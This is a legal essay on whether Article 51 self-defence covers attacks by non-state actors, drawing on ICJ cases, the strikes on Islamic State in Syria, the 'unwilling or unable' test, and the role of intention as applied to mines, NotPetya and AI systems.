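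State practice before 2001 supports Murphy's argument less. Israel and South Africa both attacked armed groups in neighbouring countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Murphy cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese's view that most states did not then accept such strikes on terrorist bases as self-defence. Anyone relying on later practice therefore has to show that states changed their view.

Murphy also criticizes the Court's statement that Israel blamed no foreign state. Israel had told the Court in writing that the evidence for attributing terrorist acts to Palestine was great, but the Court did not regard Palestine as a state for the purposes of Article 51. The Court had nevertheless let Palestine make submissions, and had treated its territory much like that of a foreign state when applying the Geneva Convention that protects civilians under occupation. Murphy calls this an unexplained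 double standard.

Scobbie divides the paragraph into three related findings, all of which he defends: Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state, it controlled the territory, and its situation differed from the one in the Security Council's resolutions. He also argues that the Court properly performed its judicial function, which is a separate question from whether it explained itself well. He cites work on courts with many judges, where readers have to allow for the bargaining needed to form a majority. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, between Iran and the United States, several judges had objected to how the Court addressed self-defence, so brevity may have seemed prudent in 2004.

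Murphy and Scobbie are partly answering different questions. Murphy is right that the judges gave no argument for the sentence about states. They cited no precedent or state practice for it, and they did not explain how it followed from the words of Article 51. Scobbie has a good case that Israel's argument would have failed anyway. But if the result is sound because several findings support it together, it does little to support using the sentence about states as a general rule. States can still cite the sentence, and it carries some weight because it comes from the Court, though it would carry much more if the judges had given reasons.

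### What the Court left open in the Congo case

The 2005 judgment concerned Ugandan troops in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who were there with its government's consent until early August 1998. Rebels based in the area were raiding Uganda, and in less than two months they carried out five serious attacks, killing or abducting many civilians. After Congo's consent ended, Uganda sent its forces further in. During August they took the towns and airports of Beni, Bunia and Watsa near the border, then advanced to Kisangani airport and deep into the interior. For several years Uganda held an area the size of Germany, either directly or through allied warlords.

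Congo sued Uganda, which pleaded self-defence. The Court gave judgment in *Armed Activities* on 19 December 2005. It found, by sixteen votes to one, that Uganda had acted unlawfully by engaging in military activities in Congo, occupying the Ituri region and supporting irregular forces (the Court's announcement, in New Vision's *ICJ Judgement on Uganda-DRC case*, 2005).

In paragraph 146 the Court found that a rebel group, the Allied Democratic Forces, had carried out the attacks. It found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government had been involved, directly or indirectly. Nobody had shown that Congo had sent the fighters, or that they acted on its behalf within Article 3(g) of the Definition of Aggression. The attacks were therefore not attributable to Congo.

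The Court therefore concluded in paragraph 147 that the circumstances for self-defence "by Uganda against the DRC" were not present. It added that it did not need to decide "whether and under what conditions" the law provides for self-defence "against large-scale attacks by irregular forces".

*Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* (2005) calls this last statement "not altogether clear". Kooijmans presumed that it referred to the parties' argument about tolerance. Uganda's counsel had argued that attacks by armed bands count as armed attacks if the territorial state tolerates those bands. Congo's counsel replied that this would greatly lower the threshold set in *Nicaragua*. If that is the question the Court left open, it concerns only how much a state must do before it becomes responsible for a group's violence, not whether the group could be an attacker in its own right.

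The Court's wording suggests a wider question, since it mentions attacks by irregular forces and no role for a state. If so, it is puzzling that the Court left the question unanswered, because if Uganda had a right to fight the rebels on Congolese soil, some of what it did in August 1998 might have been lawful. The Court condemned Uganda's use of force without considering this possibility.

Simma (2005), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, reconstructs the Court's likely reasoning. Congo had asked only about force against Congo, and the rebels' acts were not attributable to Congo, so Uganda's defence failed. On this account, the Court decided only what Congo had asked. Kooijmans, however, thought the Court was implicitly keeping to its position in the Wall opinion that an attack must be attributable to a state.

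One reply to Kooijmans, in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, is that if the Court had already settled the matter in 2004, it could simply have repeated what it said then. It is reasonable to infer that the Court had not settled it, though judges who cannot agree may also leave a question open to get a judgment finished. The Congo judgment makes it hard to maintain that the Wall opinion had closed the question, but it does not support the idea that private groups can commit armed attacks.

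### What Simma and Kooijmans would have decided

By 2005 Kooijmans no longer hesitated about the 2001 resolutions. He agreed that Congo was not responsible for the raids, and accepted that a government's failure to control armed bands is not in itself an act of the state. But he argued that if irregular fighters do something that would be an armed attack had regular troops done it, nothing in Article 51 stops the victim from defending itself.

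Kooijmans's main reason was that government authority has almost completely disappeared in parts of some countries, and bands can attack a neighbour from there without any state sending them or even being able to restrain them. He thought it would be unreasonable to deny the neighbour a right of self-defence "merely because there is no attacker State".

Simma agreed and went further, arguing that the resolutions could only be read as affirming that large-scale attacks by non-state actors can qualify as armed attacks. This claim is too strong, since supporters of the state-only reading can accept the resolutions' wording too. His account of how opinion had moved is more persuasive. He wrote that the restrictive interpretation in the Wall opinion might well have prevailed for a long time, but that the attacks of September 2001 had set off a change in what states did and accepted as law. Governments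 had been much more willing to accept that Article 51 covers defence against terrorist groups than to accept other ambitious reinterpretations of the Charter, such as the "Bush doctrine" of pre-emptive force. Simma, who had sat on the bench that gave the Wall opinion, thought the Court should urgently reconsider its restrictive interpretation.

Both judges would have applied the same tests of gravity, necessity and proportionality that govern a claim against a state. Under those tests, Uganda's operations near the border in August 1998 might still have been lawful, but the advance that began with Kisangani airport could not have been, because of how far it went and how long it lasted.

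Simma and Kooijmans agreed with the Court that Uganda had gravely breached Article 2(4). Simma complained that the judges had avoided the question by "a sleight of hand" when they could have answered it and reached the same result. He was probably right, but if so, the question made no difference to the outcome, and many judges would regard that as a good reason not to answer it.

### Self-defence as a rule of its own

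Tsagourias offers the fullest recent argument that the Court should drop any requirement that the attacker be a state. He distinguishes primary rules, which lay down rights and duties, from secondary rules, which set out what follows from a breach. In his view, Article 51 is a primary rule independent of Article 2(4), so an armed attack triggers the right of self-defence even if Article 2(4) does not bind the attacker.

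He gives several reasons for treating the two articles as independent:

- Self-defence is older. States claimed it for centuries as part of a right of self-preservation, whereas a legal prohibition on force began to emerge only in the late 1920s.
- Article 51 opens by providing that "nothing" in the Charter shall impair the right. The drafters also put it in Chapter VII, on threats to the peace, and not next to Article 2(4) in Chapter I.
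- The Court usually examines a plea of self-defence directly. In *Nicaragua* and *Armed Activities* it turned to other rules only after rejecting the plea.
- Lawyers normally interpret exceptions strictly, but the accepted scope of self-defence has grown. If it were only an exception, it would by now be swallowing the rule.

Tsagourias also denies that self-defence is a sanction for breaking the law. Roberto Ago, who reported to the International Law Commission on state responsibility, had argued that a forcible response avoids being wrongful only because the force that provoked it was wrongful. On that theory, a private group could not trigger self-defence, because the prohibition on force binds only states. Tsagourias raises two good objections. If self-defence were a sanction, it should be available against any unlawful force, not only the gravest. States should also have to wait for a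 breach before using it, yet they may sometimes act against an imminent attack.

Having rejected both ideas, Tsagourias concludes that whether an armed attack has occurred is a matter of fact. In his view, the Court's test of scale and effects describes how grave the violence was and does not make its legality part of the definition of an armed attack. He finds support in a 2018 report of the International Law Association, a body of jurists, which described self-defence as triggered "by an act, rather than the actor". India likewise told a UN meeting in 2021 that the source of an attack was irrelevant to whether the right of self-defence existed.

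The opposing view treats Article 51 as an exception to Article 2(4). Tsagourias names the legal scholars Olivier Corten and Dire Tladi among its supporters, along with Scobbie in later work, and acknowledges that *Nicaragua* contradicts his own position on this point. He also cites Corten's argument that self-defence should be interpreted restrictively in the light of Article 2(4). The argument for the opposing view is roughly that Article 2(4) prohibits force between states and self-defence exists to relax that prohibition, so self-defence should also apply only between states. On this view, an armed attack under Article 51 is a grave breach of Article 2(4), which only a state can commit.

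The last step does not follow. Suppose a bank forbids its guards to fire their guns unless someone attacks them. The rule binds only the guards, but the attacker doesn't have to be a guard. Likewise, Article 51 could be an exception to a duty that only states owe and still apply when the attacker is not a state. A supporter of the mirror argument needs a further reason why the attacker and the defender must be the same kind of actor.

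A more plausible reason is that each state owes the duty in Article 2(4) to other states. A state that attacks its neighbour can hardly complain when the neighbour strikes back, but a state with a private group on its soil may have attacked nobody, and it is unclear why it should lose the protection of that duty. This is a serious objection to using force in that state, but it does not show that the group's violence was less than an armed attack.

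Tsagourias's reasons are not decisive either. Judges may examine a plea of self-defence before the prohibition because the parties agree that force was used and dispute only whether it was justified. A drafter creating an exception might well write that nothing in the Charter shall impair the right. Corten's side treats the growth of self-defence as a reason to interpret it more strictly. The history would support too broad a right, because the old right of self-preservation covered many kinds of danger, while Article 51 requires an armed attack.

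The dispute over whether self-defence is a rule or an exception matters less than either side suggests. Even if Article 51 is fully independent, its scope depends on what *armed attack* means, and an independent rule can still apply only to attacks by states. Kooijmans and Simma reached their conclusion without settling the dispute. Tsagourias does remove one obstacle, the assumption that a non-state actor cannot commit an armed attack because it cannot breach Article 2(4). Whether Article 51 covers attacks by non-state actors then depends on its wording and the practice of states.

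He describes an armed attack as a fact, but scale and effects may not be the only facts that count. As he notes, the Court found no armed attack in *Oil Platforms* where Iran had not intended to attack the specific vessels. This does not refute him, because an attacker's intention can also be a fact.

### The three readings

All the readings of Article 51 require sufficiently grave force and a response that is necessary and proportionate. They differ on where the force must come from.

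On the **state-only reading**, an armed attack occurs only if a state's own organs use such force, or if the law treats private violence as the state's. The law may do so through attribution, or because the state sent the fighters or was substantially involved in what they did. This reading has stricter and looser forms. Uganda's argument about tolerance relied on a very loose form, which still required a responsible state but required little involvement from it. Under the Court's stricter approach, Uganda had no right of self-defence in August 1998.

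On the **group reading**, an armed attack also occurs if an organised armed group, acting for no state, uses force that would be an armed attack if regular troops had used it. The victim must show that such a group exists and carried out the attack, but does not have to connect the group to a government. Kooijmans and Simma wrote of armed bands, irregular forces and terrorist groups, and did not need to say how organised a group must be. Uganda would have had a right to act against the rebels, within the limits the two judges described.

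On the **event reading**, an armed attack occurs if sufficiently grave force strikes a state, whoever or whatever causes it. The victim must still identify the source, because Tsagourias insists that defensive force must target the attacker. But the attacker's legal status and organisation do not affect whether there was an attack. The Congo case does not help to choose between this reading and the group reading, because the rebels were an organised group. The two readings would differ if a person with no accomplices destroyed a foreign dam and drowned thousands, which would be an armed attack only on the event reading. Tsagourias's wording seems to cover this case, because he writes of non-state actors in general, and a 2004 Security Council resolution, which Murphy quotes, defined that term to include any "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority.

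## Force against Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent

In September 2014 the United States began bombing Islamic State inside Syria. The group had seized large parts of Syria and Iraq, where it ran courts, collected taxes and fielded an army, so anyone who reads Article 51 as covering attacks by non-state groups could conclude that it had committed armed attacks. But Syria had attacked neither Iraq nor the United States, and its government, which was also fighting Islamic State, had not agreed to the strikes. Even a state that could prove Islamic State was the attacker therefore still had to justify using force on Syrian territory.

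### The *Caroline*

Lawyers usually trace this problem to the 1837 raid on the *Caroline*, an American steamer. Rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and the *Caroline* was bringing them guns and supplies from the New York bank. Kurtz's *The Undeclared War between Britain and America, Part 1* recounts how, on the night of 29 December, Canadian militia under Captain Andrew Drew crossed by boat to Fort Schlosser, on the American side, where the steamer lay. They drove off the people aboard, set the ship on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. An American died in the raid.

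Within days John Forsyth, the American secretary of state, demanded an explanation of the "outrage". The lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada, Sir Francis Bond Head, defended the raid as a necessary measure of self-defence, according to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*. New York later tried McLeod for a murder committed during the raid, and the jury acquitted him. Britain had objected that he acted under military orders, and so accepted the raid as its own act.

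The two governments settled the dispute in 1842 in letters between Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, and Lord Ashburton, a British envoy. Webster conceded that self-defence could sometimes justify entering another state's territory. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) quotes his condition that the necessity be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Webster also required that the force stay within that necessity. Ashburton accepted the principle, argued that the raid had satisfied it, and offered regrets that could be construed as an apology, according to Query the Past's *A Complete 180?*. Webster dropped the matter without agreeing that the raid had been necessary.

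Webster's test depends on how urgent the danger is and does not require the territorial state to have done anything wrong. His exchange with Britain is therefore an early precedent for using force against a private band in a state that has attacked nobody. It supports the bombing of Syria less than its fame suggests. International law in 1842 had no general ban on force, so the United States could complain only that Britain had violated its territory. Drew's men also burned one boat in one night, whereas the campaign in Syria lasted years.

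### What three governments told the Security Council

Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, set out her government's case in a letter of 23 September 2014. Iraq had asked for help against Islamic State attacks from havens in Syria, so the United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence of Iraq. It also claimed to be defending itself and its allies against a group of al-Qaeda members in Syria. To justify acting on Syrian territory, Power relied on the unwilling or unable test, writing that the Syrian government had shown that it could not and would not confront the havens effectively.

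Germany joined the campaign after Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. In its letter of 10 December, it concluded that states attacked from the part of Syria that Islamic State occupied could defend themselves there without Syria's consent, because the Syrian government had no effective control over that area at the time. It did not accuse Syria of unwillingness. Belgium gave almost the same reason in its letter of 7 June 2016 and stressed that the situation was exceptional.

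The American test covers more cases than the German and Belgian one. Suppose a government controls all its territory but refuses to arrest a group that is shelling a neighbouring country. The neighbour could strike the group under the American test, but not under the German and Belgian one, because the government has not lost control of any territory. The German and Belgian test would also be of little use against an attacker in a well-governed country, where most large data centres are.

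Iraq's request for help did not by itself justify strikes in Syria. As the International Law Association points out, other states could defend Iraq by bombing Syria only if Iraq itself had a right to use force across the border. A week after the Paris attacks, the Security Council adopted resolution 2249, which called on states to take "all necessary measures" in territory held by Islamic State. The International Law Association lists this among the Council's authorisations of action against armed groups. However, the Council did not invoke its binding powers under Chapter VII, and it told states to comply with the Charter, which suggests that they still needed a legal basis of their own.

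Syria did not object to fighting Islamic State, but in letters of September 2015 it insisted that anyone fighting the group on Syrian soil coordinate with its government, and it denounced action without its consent as a violation of its sovereignty. Its protests continued, and in March 2021, after American aircraft hit Iraqi militias in Syria, it told the Security Council that the American claim of self-defence was a pretext for "acts of aggression", as Tsagourias records.

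### How many states accept the test

Counting the states that support the American “unwilling or unable” test is difficult because many states use force without explaining why it is lawful. The law professor Ashley Deeks suggested that Jordan, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates presumably relied on the test, since they too had bombed Syria, though she admitted that they had made no clear statement about it. *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* (2014), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, disputed this inference. A follow-up on the same blog, *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2015), noted that one scholarly defence of the test cited only Britain and the United States as official supporters. Lawfare, another legal site, has since published a longer list, but it includes states whose support is only implicit.

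The best evidence comes from an informal meeting of Security Council members and other states that Mexico convened on 24 February 2021. Mexico asked governments for their views without requiring them to judge a particular war. Besides Mexico, 33 states spoke, and Mexico's *Chair's summary of the Arria-formula meeting of the Security Council* (2021) acknowledges that they reached no common view.

Adil Haque's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (Just Security, 2021) lists Brazil, China, Mexico and Sri Lanka as rejecting any use of force against non-state actors without the territorial state's consent. China's delegate said that such force "shall be subject to the consent of the state concerned", and warned governments not to interfere in other countries "under the cloak of 'counter-terrorism'".

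On the other side, Haque counted nine states that claimed a broad right to act: Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Belgium's position had changed, since it no longer mentioned any loss of control by the territorial state. Not all nine explicitly adopted the unwilling or unable test, though Haque quoted versions from Australia, the Netherlands and the United States. Austria took a position in between and would allow force where a state cannot act because its authority over the area has completely collapsed.

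Another seven statements were hard to classify. Russia's delegate accepted that terrorists can commit an armed attack, but said that the victim state must ask for consent if the host state is doing all it can against them and is open to cooperation. The delegate added that bad relations between the two governments did not excuse a failure to ask. India listed three conditions, including that the host state actively sponsors the attack, and Haque thinks India probably meant that all three must be met. France had said in 2019 that it recognised self-defence against Islamic State only as an exceptional case, because the group was a "quasi-State". Its 2021 statement left out that limit, but Haque doubts that France meant to change its position.

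Haque could not identify a view from the remaining thirteen states. This count depends on how one reads the states' statements. Tsagourias cites Vietnam alongside the four states that rejected such force, while Haque could infer nothing reliable from Vietnam's statement.

More states at the meeting favoured a broad right than rejected one, but most of the UN's 193 members have never taken a position. In a position paper, Mexico (2025) argued that their silence is not consent. It relied on the International Law Commission, which treats a failure to react as acceptance only if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Mexico pointed out that many governments never see the letters that states send under Article 51. The UN does not circulate them to all members, and they are hard to find unless a government knows what to look for. The Security Council left ten such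 letters undiscussed in 2020 and seven in 2021.

This argument is good for routine letters but weaker for Syria, because every foreign ministry knew that a coalition was bombing Islamic State there. But a government might have kept quiet without accepting a legal rule, because it was glad to see the group lose or did not want a quarrel with the United States.

The Court's Congo judgment left open whether international law forbids force against non-state actors abroad without consent or a Council mandate, so Mexico overstated its case when it cited the judgment as confirming that it does. Still, the burden of proof is on those who say the test has become law, and nine broadly favourable but differing statements are far from agreement among the Charter's parties. Haque thinks the restrictive states are right about the current law.

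### Force within a state and force against it

Canada told the Security Council that its strikes were "not aimed at Syria or the Syrian people", and several other governments offered similar assurances. These assurances suggest a simple argument that the strikes did not breach Article 2(4), which forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". A missile that hits only a terrorist camp is arguably not used against the state.

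The International Law Association rejected this argument. Its committee on the use of force concluded that Article 2(4) covers any force inside another state without its consent, however brief or limited, "even if the forcible measures are limited to strikes against a non-state actor". It relied on the negotiating record of 1945. The drafters added the words about territorial integrity to reassure weaker states, and they described the prohibition as all-inclusive, with no loopholes. The committee also noted that governments could use the same argument to excuse invasions for humanitarian purposes.

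Tsagourias is less certain. He argues that affected states have generally complained of violated sovereignty, not of a breach of Article 2(4), and that a defending state with no hostile intent towards the territorial state may fall outside the article. But Syria accused another government of aggression, which is hardly a denial that force was used against it. States may also have political reasons for choosing a milder complaint. The International Law Association cites the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship that French agents blew up in New Zealand in 1985, killing a man. The governments did not treat the bombing as a breach of Article 2(4), but it may still have been a use of force.

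The committee's view is more convincing. A victim state therefore has to justify a use of force against the territorial state, which is harder than justifying a trespass.

### What could make the force lawful towards Syria

Lawyers have proposed several justifications, and they disagree about whether the territorial state must be at fault.

| Justification | Must the territorial state be at fault? | Whom may the victim target? | Would it cover the strikes on Islamic State? |
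| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution | Yes, the attack must count as its own | The state | No |
| Substantial involvement | Yes, it must have taken a serious part | The state | No |
| Unwilling or unable, as part of necessity | No, inability is enough | The group | Yes, if Syria could not or would not stop the attacks |
| Bethlehem principles | No, but fault can make it a target | The group, and sometimes a state that helps it | Yes, on the same condition |
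| Self-defence as a circumstance precluding wrongfulness | No | The group | Yes, if the harm to Syria's rights was incidental |

**Attribution** gives the clearest justification for force, because it makes the territorial state the attacker. Mexico holds that self-defence requires it. The main objection is that few victims could meet the test, and nobody seriously claimed that Islamic State's attacks were attributable to Syria. Tsagourias adds that the rules of attribution are meant to settle who is responsible after a wrong, not when a state may defend itself. Mexico replies that the looser tests are vague enough for powerful states to use against almost anyone, and that weaker, postcolonial countries are the most exposed. The victim can still ask for consent or go to the Security Council, though a hostile government may refuse and a permanent member may veto.

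**Substantial involvement**, from Article 3(g) of the Definition of Aggression, also makes the territorial state an attacker, but it should require less than control. Judge Jennings dissented in *Nicaragua* because the Court had excluded weapons and logistical support, and he could not see what a state was still forbidden to do, short of attacking with its own forces. Tsagourias points out that the 1974 drafters replaced the narrower phrase "open and active participation" with "substantial involvement", and he thinks the wider phrase can cover toleration.

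The wider test is troubling because it makes a state an armed attacker for merely tolerating a group, and makes the state's own army a possible target. States have usually been more careful. In 2001 Israel told the Security Council that Syria's support had strengthened Hezbollah's ability to attack, but it struck Hezbollah, not Syria. A supporter of the wider test can reply that Israel cited Iran's substantial involvement with terrorist groups when it attacked Iran in 2025. Resolving this dispute would not help with Islamic State, because Syria was the group's enemy.

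The **unwilling or unable test** covers a state that tries to stop an armed group but fails. The International Law Association treats the test as part of the necessity requirement, not as a new justification for force. The group must first have carried out an armed attack. The victim state must then give the state where the group operates a reasonable chance to stop it, because force is unnecessary if local police can do so. If that fails, the victim state may use proportionate force against the group, but it must separately justify using force in any other country from which the group operates. The association's committee said that a state does not become a lawful target by breaching its duty to suppress terrorists.

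The "unwilling or unable" test is vague. Deeks regards it as traditional law, but she wrote in *Unwilling or Unable* (2012) that states and scholars had hardly discussed what it requires. The test also covers two very different situations, and Ohlin suggests in *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention* (2022) that unwillingness and inability rest on different justifications. This seems right, since an unwilling state has usually failed in a duty, while a state that is simply too weak may have done everything the law requires.

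Tsagourias raises a more basic objection, which is that necessity explains why the victim needs to use force but not why the territorial state has to put up with it. If a gunman is shooting at a house from a neighbour's garden, the people inside may have to shoot back into the garden, but their need does not show that the neighbour has lost any rights. The International Law Association answers that self-defence is an exception to Article 2(4), so if a victim may use force in self-defence against a group abroad, that force does not breach the article. This is logical, but it assumes that the exception applies against a state that attacked nobody, which opponents deny. Marxsen and Peters report in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* that the legal scholar Dire Tladi studied the Charter and recent practice and concluded that self-defence against an "innocent" state is unlawful.

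Some lawyers, including Deeks, have looked for the missing reason in the law of neutrality, which lets a state at war act on neutral territory if the neutral state fails to keep the other side out. Tsagourias thinks it is a considerable leap to apply rules made for wars between states to private groups. The law of neutrality also fits poorly when the state whose territory is used is fighting the same enemy, and so is not neutral.

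The **Bethlehem principles** of 2012 give more detail on procedure. They do not require a victim state to get consent if the territorial state is unable or unwilling to act, and they count a government as unwilling if it refuses a reasonable and effective plan of action. The United States, Britain and Australia have acknowledged the principles, but few other states have. Tsagourias objects that Bethlehem never supplies a legal basis for dispensing with consent. It is also somewhat circular to let a refusal to cooperate help prove that cooperation is unnecessary. Bethlehem responds that he meant his principles to work with "the grain of the UN Charter" and to guide officials who have to make decisions. They may guide officials well, because a government that must first propose a workable plan is less likely to bomb too early, but that does not show that the law allows a state to act without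 consent.

Tsagourias's own solution separates the attacker from the territorial state. If a victim state's use of its right under Article 51 also infringes the sovereignty of a state that did not attack, he turns to Article 21 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. It provides that an act is not wrongful if it is "a lawful measure of self-defence taken in conformity with the Charter". On this view, self-defence entitles the victim to use force against Islamic State and also precludes the wrongfulness of incidental harm to Syria's rights, even if Syria has done nothing wrong.

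Article 21 may not protect a defender against claims by third states. It seems to have been written for relations between attacker and defender, and the Commission left open its effect on third states. Tsagourias argues, however, that because the rules on responsibility are general, self-defence should excuse incidental breaches of duties owed to any state.

The problem is harder if the strikes breach Article 2(4) as well as sovereignty. The International Law Association's view implies that they do, unless self-defence already justifies them. Under Article 26 of the same articles, nothing excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. Many lawyers consider the ban on force a peremptory norm. Tsagourias answers that only the ban on aggression clearly qualifies, and notes that the Commission's list of peremptory norms, which is not exhaustive,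 omits the general ban on force.

Even if Tsagourias is right, Article 21 covers only self-defence that conforms to the Charter. If Tladi is correct that the Charter does not allow force in an innocent state, Article 21 cannot excuse that force. Tsagourias accepts that the excuse depends entirely on the right of self-defence and cannot enlarge it. His account explains how the rules could fit together if Article 51 applies to groups abroad, but it cannot prove that Article 51 applies to them.

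Whether Syria could lawfully have shot down the coalition's aircraft depends on whether the strikes were lawful. If they were lawful self-defence, it could not, because a state has no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. If they were unlawful and grave enough, they might have been armed attacks on Syria. Tsagourias thinks they were not, because the coalition had no aggressive intent towards Syria. He finds few cases in which the state where such operations took place claimed a right of self-defence, and most of them concerned foreign troops who stayed. Syria claimed this right in 2021 over the American presence, and Iraq said in 2016 that it might invoke Article 51 against Turkish forces on its soil. Neither government acted on these statements.

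## Stray mines and self-spreading code

Al-Qaeda, Hamas and Islamic State all meant to harm the countries they attacked. A rogue AI might cripple a country's power grid without any aim concerning that country, and it is doubtful whether a program has intentions in the legal sense. If an armed attack requires hostile intention, the victim's claim of self-defence could fail however bad the damage. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) came close to requiring hostile intention in a 2003 case involving sea mines.

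### The mine that hit the *Bridgeton*

During the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, both sides laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and neutral shipping suffered heavily. On 24 July 1987 the *Bridgeton*, an American-flagged ship, struck a mine. On 16 October a missile hit another, the *Sea Isle City*, in Kuwaiti waters and injured six of its crew. Three days later American destroyers attacked two Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged the warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* and injured ten sailors, and American forces attacked two more platform complexes as part of a larger operation. The United States reported both operations to the Security Council as self-defence.

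Iran sued under a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ (2003) rejected the US plea of self-defence but awarded Iran no reparation, because it also found that the attacks had not breached the treaty's guarantee of free commerce (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*).

The American case on the *Sea Isle City* failed for lack of proof. The United States had to show that Iran fired the missile, but the satellite pictures were unclear. The main witness, a Kuwaiti officer, testified ten years later that he had seen a missile pass overhead.

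The judges then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was behind every incident up to October 1987, and considered intention in deciding whether the incidents together made an armed attack. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away, they wrote, could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular. American forces had boarded an Iranian vessel carrying mines, but there was no evidence that it was laying them specifically against the United States. Nor had anyone shown that whoever laid the mine that hit the *Bridgeton* had "the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels". Even taken together, the incidents did not seem to the Court to be among the "most grave" uses of force.

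Lawyers disagree about whether this passage states a general requirement. Green, in *Self-Defence*, thinks the most logical reading is that the lack of intention was decisive. An attacker would then have to intend to hit the state that claims self-defence, not just somebody. On a weaker reading, which Green traces to the legal scholar Dino Kritsiotis, intention is one factor in how grave an incident is, so a catastrophic but unaimed strike could still be an armed attack. Green objects that the Court never linked intention to gravity in this way.

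The weaker reading fits the rest of the judgment better. The United States had told the Security Council that Iran laid the mines near the *Samuel B. Roberts* intending to sink or damage American ships. If specific intention were a requirement, the judges would have had good reason to examine that allegation. Instead, they wrote that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, and they rejected the claim "in view of all the circumstances". The only circumstance they named was the weak evidence that Iran was responsible. The Court also based its remarks about the *Bridgeton* on an assumption it made for the sake of argument.

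In the earlier *Nicaragua* case, the Court found it hard to classify some cross-border incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica because it knew little about the circumstances or their "possible motivations". Green counts this as further support for an intention requirement, but the support is weak, because knowing why soldiers crossed a border helps a court tell an invasion from a lost patrol whether or not intention is part of the definition of an armed attack.

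Green agrees that the strict reading would be bad law. Suppose a state scatters mines across a busy shipping lane without warning, and one sinks a passing ship. The state has used force unlawfully and broken the laws of war, but under the strict reading no victim would have a right to self-defence, because the mines were not meant for anyone in particular. Green quotes William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, who wrote that such attacks cannot enjoy "special immunity from the right of self-defence". The strict reading would also reward states for attacking indiscriminately. Green adds that no treaty on self-defence mentions the attacker's intention, that governments do not ask about it when they judge one another's claims, and that a state may have no single intention because its many officials have different aims.

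### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-accounting program, to plant malicious code on the computers of businesses that used it. The code, known as NotPetya, then spread by itself. It exploited a flaw in Windows and reused passwords it found in a computer's memory, so one infected machine in a Ukrainian branch office could bring down a multinational's whole network. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

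The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, FedEx lost about $400 million, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The code even reached companies in Russia, including the oil producer Rosneft.

In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military. The White House called the operation "reckless and indiscriminate" and described it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denied involvement.

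None of these governments appears to have called NotPetya an armed attack in public, and none claimed a right of self-defence. This is weak evidence about the role of intention, because there were other reasons for restraint. The harm was mostly economic, and states disagree about whether economic harm can ever reach the required scale and effects. Governments named a culprit only after almost eight months, when force could hardly have been necessary to stop the attack. They may also have wanted to avoid escalating a quarrel with a nuclear power.

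The case shows what a requirement of specific intention would mean for software that spreads by itself. If a version of NotPetya aimed only at Ukraine also shut down hospitals in Denmark and killed hundreds of patients, Denmark would be in the position of the *Bridgeton*'s owners. On the strict reading, it would have suffered no armed attack, although Ukraine, hit by the same code, might have.

### Johnston on the armed attack threshold

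Katie Johnston argues that a state's use of AI, even fully autonomous AI, has no significant effect on what counts as an armed attack. Her article, *Artificial Intelligence and the "Armed Attack" Threshold in International Law*, is part of International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026).

Johnston contrasts the rules on how to fight a war, which cover how and why soldiers decide to strike, with the rules on resorting to force, which do not. She holds that the definition of an armed attack contains no subjective element such as fault or intention, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine began the use of force, or whether either was mistaken. If an air-defence system misreads a radar image and shoots down a foreign aircraft, whether that counts as an armed attack still depends on how grave the result is.

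She also denies that using AI can by itself make force more or less grave. This seems right. A system that hits a thousand targets in a minute carries out a graver attack than one that hits a single target, but the reason is the extra damage, which a thousand human pilots could also cause.

Johnston accepts that AI requires some new thinking about when an attack is imminent. She also expects other rules, notably those on attribution, to determine many of the consequences of military AI. Those rules may develop, and she thinks the standards in the law on force should not change before they do.

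The easiest answer to the *Bridgeton* passage for anyone who takes her position is that it was unnecessary to the result, or that it concerned the gravity of the incident. Some national positions are also awkward for her view. The United States, for example, lists an actor's intent among the factors it would consider in classifying a cyber operation. But listing intent as a factor doesn't make it a requirement, and a government can use evidence of intent to judge a doubtful incident without needing it in a clear one.

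### Buchan on intention and causation

In the same volume, Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks a similar question about Article 2(4). Suppose a state deploys an AI system that then does forcible damage in another country, which the state never intended. Has the state broken the prohibition? Most writers on the subject would say no, because they think that Article 2(4) requires intention. Buchan distinguishes three versions of that requirement:

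- **Specific intent**: the state meant to hit a particular target in another country, and hit it.
- **Hostile intent**: the state meant to use force against that country, even if it hit the wrong target there.
- **General intent**: the state meant to use force against somebody, wherever the damage fell.

Most writers who address the point favour hostile intent. Green's "specific intent" is closer to this second version, since the Court would have accepted an intention to harm other American ships. Buchan rejects all three, and negligence as well. In his view, a state breaches Article 2(4) if its conduct causes forcible effects in another state, whatever it intended.

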